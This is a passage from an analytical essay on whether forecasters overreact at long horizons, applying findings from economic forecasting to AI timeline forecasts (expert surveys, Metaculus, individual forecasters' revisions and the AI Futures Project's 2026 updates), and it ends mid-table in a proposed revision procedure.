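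Bonaglia and colleagues face the same difficulty. When a predictor changes slowly and the data cover only a few independent periods, a slope can look stronger than it is, and the problem gets worse at longer horizons. They adjusted their bond results for this and still found larger effects at longer maturities, but they did not adjust their regressions of forecast errors.

Neither study had individual forecasts. Averages leave open whether most forecasters overreact a little or a few overreact a lot.

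### Booms, busts and distant expectations

One might expect the most exaggerated forecasts to do the most damage. Halperin and Mazlish tested this by asking what happened to GDP and investment after growth forecasts rose, allowing for the state of the economy at the time:

| Change in growth, in standard deviations | Same year | 1 year later | 2 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, after a rise in short-term expectations | +0.28 | +0.34 | −0.32 |
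| GDP, after a rise in long-term expectations | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.07 |
| Investment, after a rise in short-term expectations | +0.33 | +0.22 | −0.31 |
| Investment, after a rise in long-term expectations | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.05 |

(Short-term expectations cover the current year and the next two, and long-term ones cover years six to ten. Each row shows the effect of a rise of one standard deviation over a year.)

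After a rise in short-term expectations, GDP and investment boomed and then fell, but they barely changed after a rise in long-term expectations. The fall depends heavily on the financial crisis. When changes in expectations from 2005 to 2007 were excluded, the boom remained, but the fall two years later was only −0.08 for GDP and −0.12 for investment, and neither was statistically significant.

This seems to conflict with the American evidence on LTG, which linked long-term optimism about company earnings to investment booms and poor stock returns. Halperin and Mazlish found something similar for the United States, where growth forecasts for years six to ten accounted for 24% of the variation in stock returns over the next three years, compared with 4% for short-term forecasts. But across 34 countries, the long-term forecasts accounted for less than 1%. High short-term forecasts did predict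 poor returns, mostly within the next year. The United States may be unusual, or long-term GDP forecasts may be a poor substitute for earnings forecasts in countries where company profits are less closely tied to the national economy.

Companies may also have little reason to act on economists' distant forecasts. Someone deciding whether to build a factory probably cares more about sales over the next three years than about average GDP growth in years six to ten. Changes in those forecasts can be small in absolute terms even when they are large in standard deviations. If economists raise their growth forecast for years six to ten from 2.0% to 2.2% a year and none of the increase is justified, they will overestimate the size of the economy at the end of the decade by about 1%, which is less than the error an unexpected recession can cause within a year.

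## How AI timeline forecasts have moved, 2016 to December 2026

The economists discussed so far forecast a number for a known year, whereas AI timeline forecasters estimate when AI will reach a stated level of ability. They usually give a median date, the date by which they see a 50% chance of this having happened, and move it when they change their minds.

Measuring such a move properly takes two forecasts of the same milestone by the same people. These are surprisingly rare, partly because forecasters use many milestones that sound alike:

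| Milestone | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labor | Take over every occupation completely |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Definitions vary, but most require AI to do nearly all mental work at least as well as people |
| Automated Coder | Write software so well that an AI company would sooner lay off all its programmers than give up AI |
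| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace a team of the world's best human AI researchers |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Beat top human experts at virtually all tasks |

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and her research project AI Impacts have run four large surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

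Mowshowitz notes in *AI Impacts Survey* that the combined forecast's median date for high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2060 in the six years between the first two surveys. By October 2023, just over a year later, it was 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in between. The median date for full automation of labor moved further, from 2164 to 2116.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked nearly the same questions as the earlier surveys, so a change of wording cannot explain the shift. A change of respondents might explain some of it, because the researchers recruited from six publication venues in 2023 and only two in 2022. The headline dates also come from different samples, so they don't show how far any individual's forecast moved.

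Wording made a large difference within each survey. In 2023 the forecasts for the two milestones were 69 years apart, although machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job too. Respondents may picture something different when they think about whole occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this sensitivity to wording among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk of oversampling researchers who are optimistic about their field.

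The headline date also depends on how the researchers combine the answers. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, half the participants gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The other half gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. If someone answers 10%, 20% and 35% to the second version, the date at which she reaches 50% comes from the fitted curve, not from her answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, showed that the headline results depend on judgment calls in both the fitting and the averaging.

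The shift toward earlier dates seems to have continued in the 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

### Metaculus and two forecasters with long records

People can update their forecasts on the website Metaculus at any time, so its medians can show changes sooner than a survey can. It has two long-running questions about general AI. The easier one asks when a single system will pass a few tests of conversation, reading, school mathematics and video-game play. The harder one adds a tougher conversation test and some physical work, such as assembling a model car.

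The median for the easier question moved from around 2040 to before 2030 in the spring of 2022, when Google and DeepMind released several new systems within weeks of each other. The median for the harder question was several decades away in 2020 but had moved to the early 2030s by the end of 2024, after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. The community's dates moved later during 2025. Its membership changes constantly, so some of these movements may come from new forecasters rather than from people changing their minds.

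Individual records avoid that problem. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, have pieced together their own median dates for AGI:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
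| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

The fastest shift, Kokotajlo's move from 2050 to 2030 during 2020, is also one of the least reliable. The 2050 figure is a rough guess based on his 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040. The 2030 figure comes from a remark that there was about a 50% chance of passing the "point of no return" by then, which could happen before AGI arrives. Later entries also mix definitions. In November 2023, for example, he gave 2027 as his median for when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely.

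Lifland started from a much later date, partly because he suspected that people who work on AI safety were more likely than others to expect AGI soon. He moved his median ten years earlier in July 2022, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. By April 2025 he had moved it 29 years earlier in total, and the gap between the two men's forecasts had shrunk from 31 years to three.

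Both then pushed their dates back. Kokotajlo thought progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland had corrected errors in his forecasting model and seen evidence that AI tools slowed some programmers down. The forecaster Peter Wildeford also pushed his date back in 2025, but Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, moved his earlier.

Several newspapers made the change in the AI Futures Project's forecast look bigger than it was. They compared 2027, the most likely single year when the scenario was published, with newer median dates. The most likely year and the median can differ a good deal even in the same forecast. Someone might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still put only 35% on arrival by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

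### The reversal in 2026

In February 2026 the evidence still seemed to support the later dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

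By then, however, some short-range forecasts already looked too low. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which measures AI systems by their time horizon. This is the length of the tasks they complete about half the time, in hours of work for a human expert. The best horizon was about five hours in January, and she expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. About a month later, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026), a new model had reached about 12 hours. That estimate was very imprecise (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours), but she now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

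Her estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026 hardly changed. She had put it at 10% in January. Other forecasters told her this was a bit high, but after the new result she concluded that 10% was about right.

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only slight further changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, despite a new forecasting method. They had relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knew how long a horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. They now preferred to measure how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolate that. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they would be twice as fast after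 six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after 18 months.

A much larger revision came on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

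In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. In November all six authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless progress was deliberately and substantially slowed. The median was February 2027 among only those runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

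They also gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. They use this milestone for AGI, so these forecasts can be compared with the table of median dates. Anyone who gave more than 50% has a median before 2028. So the AI Futures Project more than reversed the 2025 lengthening of timelines after about a year, while the much larger shortening between 2018 and 2024 has never reversed.

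Others shortened their timelines at about the same time. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had come to expect superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself thought a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not. He worried that some people were shortening their timelines too much, but thought many should have made much of the change months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their rapid progress all along.

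These forecasts don't form a single series. Mowshowitz distinguishes three dates: when AI takes over AI research, when people can no longer change the outcome, and when AI visibly takes control. Paul Christiano's November warning that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months concerns a different event from Patel's date, and it describes a risk, not a median forecast.

These updates also rely heavily on the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues call the METR report their biggest source of evidence, and Mowshowitz describes many of the other changes as responses to it. If METR had overestimated Anthropic's speed, many of the new dates would be too early for the same reason.

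### A panel that expects a longer wait

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. It reports forecasts from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, people with very good records in earlier forecasting tournaments. AGI here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

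The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen in 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance that it would happen in 2065 or earlier.

These dates are conditional, so they are earlier than an ordinary median would be. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the experts' even odds in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.

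The AI Futures Project's 2027 date is for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a narrower milestone, so some of the difference comes from definitions. But Top-Expert-Dominating AI requires at least as much ability as the panel's AGI, and Lifland and colleagues give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel's conditions on price and sales and the need for most panelists to agree could add some delay, but hardly decades, so most of the gap must be real disagreement about AI.

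The panel also answered earlier, between April 20 and May 11, 2026, six months before the METR report. We have no earlier answer from the panel to the same AGI question, but it answered another question twice, nine months apart. Members predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

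The same people answered, so a change of respondents can't explain this rise. Most of them changed their forecasts little. 15% raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered it by that much, and these changes partly cancel out in the average.

The panel's questions need careful reading. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how the wording of a different question led people to misreport the answers as probabilities.

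### How accurate the forecasts have been

Most of the dates above are still in the future, so researchers have mainly checked short-range forecasts of test scores and company revenue. The most extensive comparison is Todd (2026), *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they predicted in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

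Todd was scoring his own forecasts as well as other people's. These are some of his examples:

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
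| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd's first two forecasts were already higher than those of most experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. He says his early forecasts were too low because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last. He therefore often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also failed to appreciate that, with steady exponential progress, a score is likely to double from 10% to 20% as easily as it doubled from 2% to 4%.

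If other forecasters made the same compromise, the misses in the table are closer to one mistake than to five independent ones. They would show that people underestimated a particular acceleration, but they would be weaker evidence that people always expect too little.

Some forecasts were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined one-year forecasts by a different group. The group's median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Its forecasts were too low for OSWorld, a test of computer use (60% against an actual 72.6%), and Cybench, a test of hacking skills (62% against 82%).

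Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depend heavily on who is asked. The group that Epoch AI studied expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025, while most of the panel that Todd joined in August 2025 expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. A chart combining the two medians would suggest a sharp loss of confidence during 2025 that may not have happened.

Forecasters were also right to expect little visible effect on GDP and employment so far. Todd expected the leading AI companies' revenue to reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, which may have been too optimistic. People seem to have underestimated AI's capabilities more than its effect on the wider economy.

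Todd estimates that AI progress has run at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which makes the scenario slightly too fast overall but one of the most accurate forecasts he checked. However, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is now speeding up its own development as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. If both are right, the scenario was too early on most measures of progress but too late on AI's contribution to its own development, which matters most for what comes next.

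A few longer forecasts have also been tested. The 2016 survey asked researchers about 32 specific milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited their predictions in 2023 and judged them "just right" overall. An article in Planned Obsolescence, however, found that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Both could be true, because predictions that are about right on average across 32 milestones can still be badly wrong about the few that involve language.

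Forecasts missed most clearly in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In 2025, a quarter of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Todd put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

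A median of 2054 leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date, so an early arrival doesn't by itself contradict the forecast. But the typical researcher expected to wait about 30 years, and AI was solving important open problems in less than two years.

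## What the horizon findings imply for AI timeline forecasts

If people overreact most when they forecast the distant future, someone who moves their AGI forecast ten years closer after trying a new AI model has probably moved it too far. But the evidence for this comes from forecasts of growth, inflation and profits, and forecasts of when something will first happen behave differently.

### The case for discounting a revision

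*What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, already makes a version of this argument, describing a "boom-bust cycle" in discussion of AI. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours added that the swing from urgency in early 2025 to calm that October had probably gone too far, and that the swing back probably was too. It based this on earlier changes of mood, not on economic research. Halperin and Mazlish suggest that long-range economic forecasts may overreact because they depend more on weak and noisy signals, but they don't discuss AI. Neither source connects the two ideas, so the connection is an inference, though there is a good case for it.

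Most news about AI is weak evidence about distant dates. A new model's test scores are a fair guide to next year's models but a poor guide to whether AI will be able to do every job in 2045. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people a card from one of two equally likely decks and asked how likely each deck was. They varied the mix of cards to make some draws strong evidence and others very weak. People reacted too much to cards that should have moved them from 50% to less than about 64%, and too little to stronger evidence. On the curve fitted to their answers, a card that should have moved them to 52% moved them to about 53%, and one that should have moved them to 90% moved them only to about 83%.

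News about AI is also vivid. Carlsmith noticed in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that many people become much more worried about AI when they try a new model, even though anyone could have predicted that better models were coming. Timeline forecasts could easily shift in the same way. A forecaster who expected a model this good by now has learned nothing from its release, however impressive it feels to use. 80,000 Hours adds that AI may have become useful enough for ordinary workplaces. Many people would then start using it at once, and steady progress would feel like a sudden acceleration.

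But Carlsmith's remedy is to change one's mind sooner, not less. He thinks people go wrong before the release, when they know AI will improve but don't yet take it seriously. If he is right, the jump in worry when a model comes out is late rather than excessive, and discounting it would make the original mistake worse.

AGI forecasters also rarely get feedback. Stock analysts could look back at how thousands of companies had grown, whereas AGI will arrive at most once. Forecasters can therefore go on exaggerating or ignoring the news for decades.

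Some forecasters may have ignored the news. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether researchers' timelines in surveys have shortened because of real progress or because of an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away, which Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh described in 2014. Someone with this habit hardly reacts to news, and their predicted date moves a year later every year. The median in the AI Impacts surveys was 45 years away in 2016 and 24 years away in 2023. The 2023 figure falls inside the habitual range, but the 2016 figure doesn't, and neither do the forecasts from late 2026 that put AGI only a year or two away.

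### Small changes of mind and large changes of date

Forecasters usually report a median date, which can move a long way when their beliefs have hardly changed. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, as long as AGI hasn't arrived, it has the same chance p of arriving in each year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The median is the point where this falls to one half:

median wait in years = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p).

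| Chance per year | Median wait | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 10% |
| 2% | 34 years | 18% |
| 3% | 23 years | 26% |
| 6% | 11 years | 46% |
| 10% | 7 years | 65% |

Raising the annual chance of arrival from 2% to 3% brings the median arrival date more than 11 years closer, but it raises the chance of arrival within ten years by only eight percentage points. A one-point increase brings the median 35 years closer if the annual chance starts at 1%, and less than eight months closer if it starts at 10%.

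Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for human-level AI from about 2070 to about 2050, though he had only raised his probability of it arriving by 2040 from 30% to 40%.

The same arithmetic magnifies forecast noise. A forecaster who wavers between 2% and 3% will report dates 11 years apart without any news. Large swings in distant medians could therefore be overreaction, noise or small, sensible updates, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

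The chance of arrival probably isn't the same every year, which can make the median even more sensitive to small changes in assumptions. 80,000 Hours argues that the years from 2028 to 2032 may be decisive, because AI companies have grown by drawing chips, electricity and technical staff away from other uses, and little will be left to draw by about 2032. Suppose the yearly chance is high for the next six years and then drops to 2%. If it is 8% in those six years, the median is more than 15 years away. At 10% the median is nine years away, and at 12% it is a little over five. The chance of arrival within the six years varies much less, at 39%, 47% and 54%. Two forecasters can therefore publish medians about ten years apart even if their yearly chances for the next six years differ by only four percentage points.

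### Progress that accumulates and a pace that may not last

In the experiments, overreaction almost disappeared when shocks were permanent, because the series had no normal level for people to misjudge. AI's abilities are closer to that case than economic growth is. Once AI can solve a kind of problem, later systems can usually solve it too, so a forecaster shouldn't expect a jump in ability to fade the way a jump in economic growth does.

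LTG is a forecast of how fast earnings will grow, and analysts went wrong by expecting fast growth to last too long. The closest parallel in AI forecasting is the assumed speed of future progress. This parallel is an inference, since neither the LTG studies nor the experiments tested it, but simple arithmetic shows why the assumed speed matters.

Suppose a milestone requires AI to complete tasks about a thousand times as long as it can now, which is ten doublings. If the length doubles every seven months, the milestone is 70 months away. Now AI improves faster than expected:

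| What the forecaster concludes | Months until arrival |
|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 70 |
| AI is one doubling further ahead, but the pace is the same | 63 |
| Doublings will take four months for one year, then seven again | 61 |
| Doublings will take four months for two years, then seven again | 52 |
| Doublings will take four months from now on | 40 |

If AI ability doubles every seven months, one unexpected extra doubling should make the forecast arrival date seven months earlier, as long as the pace of later doublings stays the same. If the forecaster instead decides that the doubling time has permanently fallen to four months, and ten doublings remain, the forecast date becomes 30 months earlier. If the faster pace lasts only a year, that forecast will be 21 months too early.

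Misjudging the pace of progress causes a larger error in the arrival date the further away the milestone is. Assuming a doubling time of seven months instead of four changes the date by nine months if three doublings are left, and by 60 months if 20 are left. An error about the current level shifts the date by the same number of months however far away the milestone is. In this respect, misjudging the pace resembles Carla's mistake about the long-run mean, which hardly affected her next forecast but dominated her distant ones.

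It is often hard to tell which of the two has changed. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that AI's time horizon on METR's tasks had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. He noted that the faster pace in 2025 could be due to a single jump when OpenAI released its o3 model, with progress closer to the old rate since then. For the next two years he assumed a doubling time of 170 days, nearly halfway back from the 2025 figure to the historical one.

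At that pace, he expected AI to complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability in about four years, which implies between eight and nine doublings. The same number of doublings would take a little over three years with a doubling time of 135 days, and nearly five years with one of 210 days.

According to 80,000 Hours, more than two-thirds of the improvement in the reasoning models of late 2024 came from giving them longer to think before answering. There were enough chips to go from no thinking time to a minute, but not to repeat that increase many times over, so this was mostly a one-off gain in level that forecasters had mistaken for a faster pace of progress. But AI companies have so far found a new source of improvement whenever one has run down, and a series of one-off gains can add up to a steady pace.

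Assumptions about what happens after the measured trend ends can matter more than the trend. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, a reader pointed out that doublings every 125 days would bring month-long tasks only about six months earlier than Greenblatt forecast in 2025. Yet Greenblatt's median for fully automating AI research had moved by two years. Most of the change must have come from his views about the later stages, for which there is much less data.

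The most serious objection to treating the pace of AI progress like LTG is that AI may have no normal pace to return to. A company's growth tends to slow as it gets bigger and competitors catch up. If AI speeds up AI research, progress could keep accelerating, and the record from before that acceleration would be a poor guide. Limits on chips and electricity work against this. A forecaster can reasonably start from the long record, but has less reason to stay close to it than an analyst forecasting a company's earnings.

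### Tests that do not have to wait for AGI

Researchers can check whether people revise their AGI forecasts sensibly, even though nobody can yet calculate the error in a forecast for 2040. This works only if the forecasts give the probability that AGI will arrive by a fixed date.

A rational forecaster does not expect to revise such a probability up or down on average. If she expected her probability of AGI by 2035 to be higher next month, she should raise it now. Carlsmith concludes that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. One of his readers applied the same idea to people who keep changing their minds. A rational forecaster at 20% has at most a 2/3 chance of reaching 30%, and from there at most a 7/8 chance of returning to 20%. The chance of making that round trip ten times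 is below half a percent.

Median dates fail this test even for rational forecasters. If a forecaster gives AGI a constant 2% chance per year, her median stays 34 years away for as long as AGI has not arrived. Over ten years without AGI, her median date would move from 2060 to 2070, even though her estimate of the annual chance stayed the same.

Her fixed-date probabilities are better behaved, but they still have to be interpreted carefully. She gives AGI an 18.3% chance of arriving within ten years. After one year without AGI, nine years remain and the chance falls to 16.6%. This fall looks predictable because it is 98% likely, but the average is still 18.3%, because there is a 2% chance that AGI arrives that year and the probability jumps to 100%. Anyone still forecasting AGI has only seen years in which it didn't arrive, so a slow drift toward later dates is not a sign of bias.

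Since 2018, forecast dates have mostly become much earlier, though without any news they should have become later. Successive revisions mostly went in the same direction, apart from the reversal in 2025. By the usual definition, this pattern suggests underreaction more than overreaction. But many of these forecasters know each other and respond to the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests.

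### How much movement is too much

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, worked out how much a rational person's probability should move. They start from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, become more certain. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero when the person is sure. A rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of information arrives.

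For a single revision from p to q, a little algebra gives

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The left-hand side is excess movement, which is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. A rational forecaster expects q to equal p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Take someone whose chance of AGI by 2035 goes from 30% to 50%, then to 35%, then to 55%:

| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess |
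|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 0.0400 | −0.0400 | 0.08 |
| 50% to 35% | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.00 |
| 35% to 55% | 0.0400 | −0.0200 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.1025 | −0.0375 | 0.14 |

She has changed her mind three times and is less certain than when she started. She could still be updating rationally, because the equality holds only on average. Suppose that at 30% she was waiting for a result with a 60% chance of raising her probability to 50% and a 40% chance of ruling out AGI by 2035. The first outcome gives an excess of 0.08 and the second an excess of −0.12, which cancel when weighted by their chances. If every step brought information of this kind, a rational forecaster could have up to a 29% chance of following the whole path.

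Showing that a forecaster is irrational from a single path takes far more movement. In the 2019 working paper, Augenblick and Rabin derive limits that a rational person will exceed at most 5% of the time before the question is settled. For someone who starts at 30%, the limit is about 2.5, which is more than 60 changes of 20 percentage points each. Augenblick and Rabin think the true limits are lower. To test many forecasts together, they recommend at least 3 units of total movement, which would take about 30 paths like the one in the table.

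Greenblatt has published a real series of this kind. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. He lowered it to about 15% after OpenAI released GPT-5. In April 2026 he raised it to a bit below 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The movement in this series is about 0.03 and the excess is about 0.05. The probability of a rational forecaster following this path could be as high as about 45%, so the series provides almost no evidence of overreaction.

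He also called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", which describes forecast noise fairly well. Noise with a standard deviation of σ adds 2σ² to the expected excess of each revision. If the forecaster in the table had noise of ten points, it would account for 0.06 of her 0.14.

Where there are enough data, people seem to revise their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 forecasters who answered questions about 291 world events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. For noise alone to explain the excess, it would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points at a probability of 50%, which they thought implausibly high. Forecasters who showed excess movement in one half of a year tended to show it in the other half too, so it seems to be partly a personal trait.

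These events were much closer in time than most forecast dates for AGI. The study by Augenblick and colleagues addresses horizon more directly, because it separates movements in odds and prices by the time left until the outcome. It uses bets on more than 20,000 sporting events and prices of options on the S&P 500. The odds moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified early in a game, and less than it justified late in a game. These errors largely offset each other over whole events, and Augenblick and Rabin had found only about 5% excess movement in the same betting market. Option prices moved too much until about ten trading days before the options expired, and too little after that.

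This is the best evidence that overreaction increases with the horizon for probabilities as well as for forecasts of amounts. But the long horizons here are only the length of a basketball game or the several months before an option expires. Nobody knows whether the pattern continues over decades.

Another weakness of the test for AI timelines is that it also picks up people who started too low and corrected slowly, because it measures how strongly people tend to move back toward 50%. Someone who goes from 5% to 10%, 20% and then 40% has an excess of 0.245, more than the forecaster who went back and forth, even though repeated rises look like underreaction. Anyone who uses the test on AI forecasts should therefore also check whether successive revisions tend to reverse or continue.

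The test for excess movement in beliefs cannot be applied to published dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational person's expected value for a quantity could follow almost any path unless we know how uncertain the person was. Median dates are harder still to test, since they can drift predictably even when the forecaster is rational. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more promising because the Institute keeps questioning the same people. To test for an effect of horizon, it would need to ask them repeatedly about many fixed dates, some of them close enough to settle soon.

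### When a discount would have made forecasts worse

So far, discounting AI forecasts would mostly have made them less accurate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that began in 2021, in which forecasters predicted scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 67.5%. If they had halved the expected gain, they would have predicted about 50.6% and missed by about 17 points instead of 10. Forecasters were too low again in the follow-up contest for 2023.

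Adjusting a forecast toward the past trend can fail completely when that trend was measured on the wrong scale. On ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, OpenAI's models improved from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, before o3 scored 87.5% that December. A forecaster who relied on the four-year record would have expected the next few percentage points to take years.

OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question on computing to get that result, so it also looked like a one-off, and giving it less weight would have been sensible. A year later, according to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI matched the result for $11 a question.

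The clearest case is Benjamin Todd, who habitually split the difference between the old trend and the new one. The horizon findings support roughly this approach, but it left his forecasts too low. Similarly, anyone who took 80,000 Hours' February 2026 warning as a reason to hold back would have seen many forecasters move to even earlier dates by November.

None of this rules out overreaction in distant forecasts. Most of the scored forecasts looked less than two years ahead, and economists' forecasts overreact to news only at horizons of two years or more. AI could still disappoint later, as the companies with the highest LTG did, if forecasters expect fast progress to last longer than it does. But in the clearest long-range miss so far, researchers underestimated progress, expecting AI to take decades to solve famous open problems in mathematics.

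A discount would have helped with some news of slower progress. One reader of Greenblatt's 2025 post asked whether he was reacting too strongly to a single model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. If he had lowered his probability from 25% to 20% instead of 15%, he would have been closer to the view he held in April 2026. That later view could also be wrong, but the example shows why forecasters should discount news of slowdowns as well as accelerations.

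### A procedure for revising an AI timeline

Forecasters can start by defining exactly what AI must be able to do, then give the probability that it will happen by several fixed dates, such as the ends of 2030, 2035 and 2045. They can calculate the median from these probabilities if someone asks for it. This prevents a small change of mind from looking like a large one, and makes it possible to check the revisions later.

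News justifies revising a timeline forecast only to the extent that it was unexpected. If the last forecast already assumed that a model as good as the latest one would exist by now, its release is no reason to change the forecast.

Then separate what the news reveals about the current level of ability from what it suggests about the pace. Suppose a year ago the milestone was 12 doublings away and each was taking seven months. After a normal year, it should now be 72 months away. The table shows what to make of a year with three doublings, and of a year with only one:

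| | After three doublings | After one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings left | 9 | 11 |
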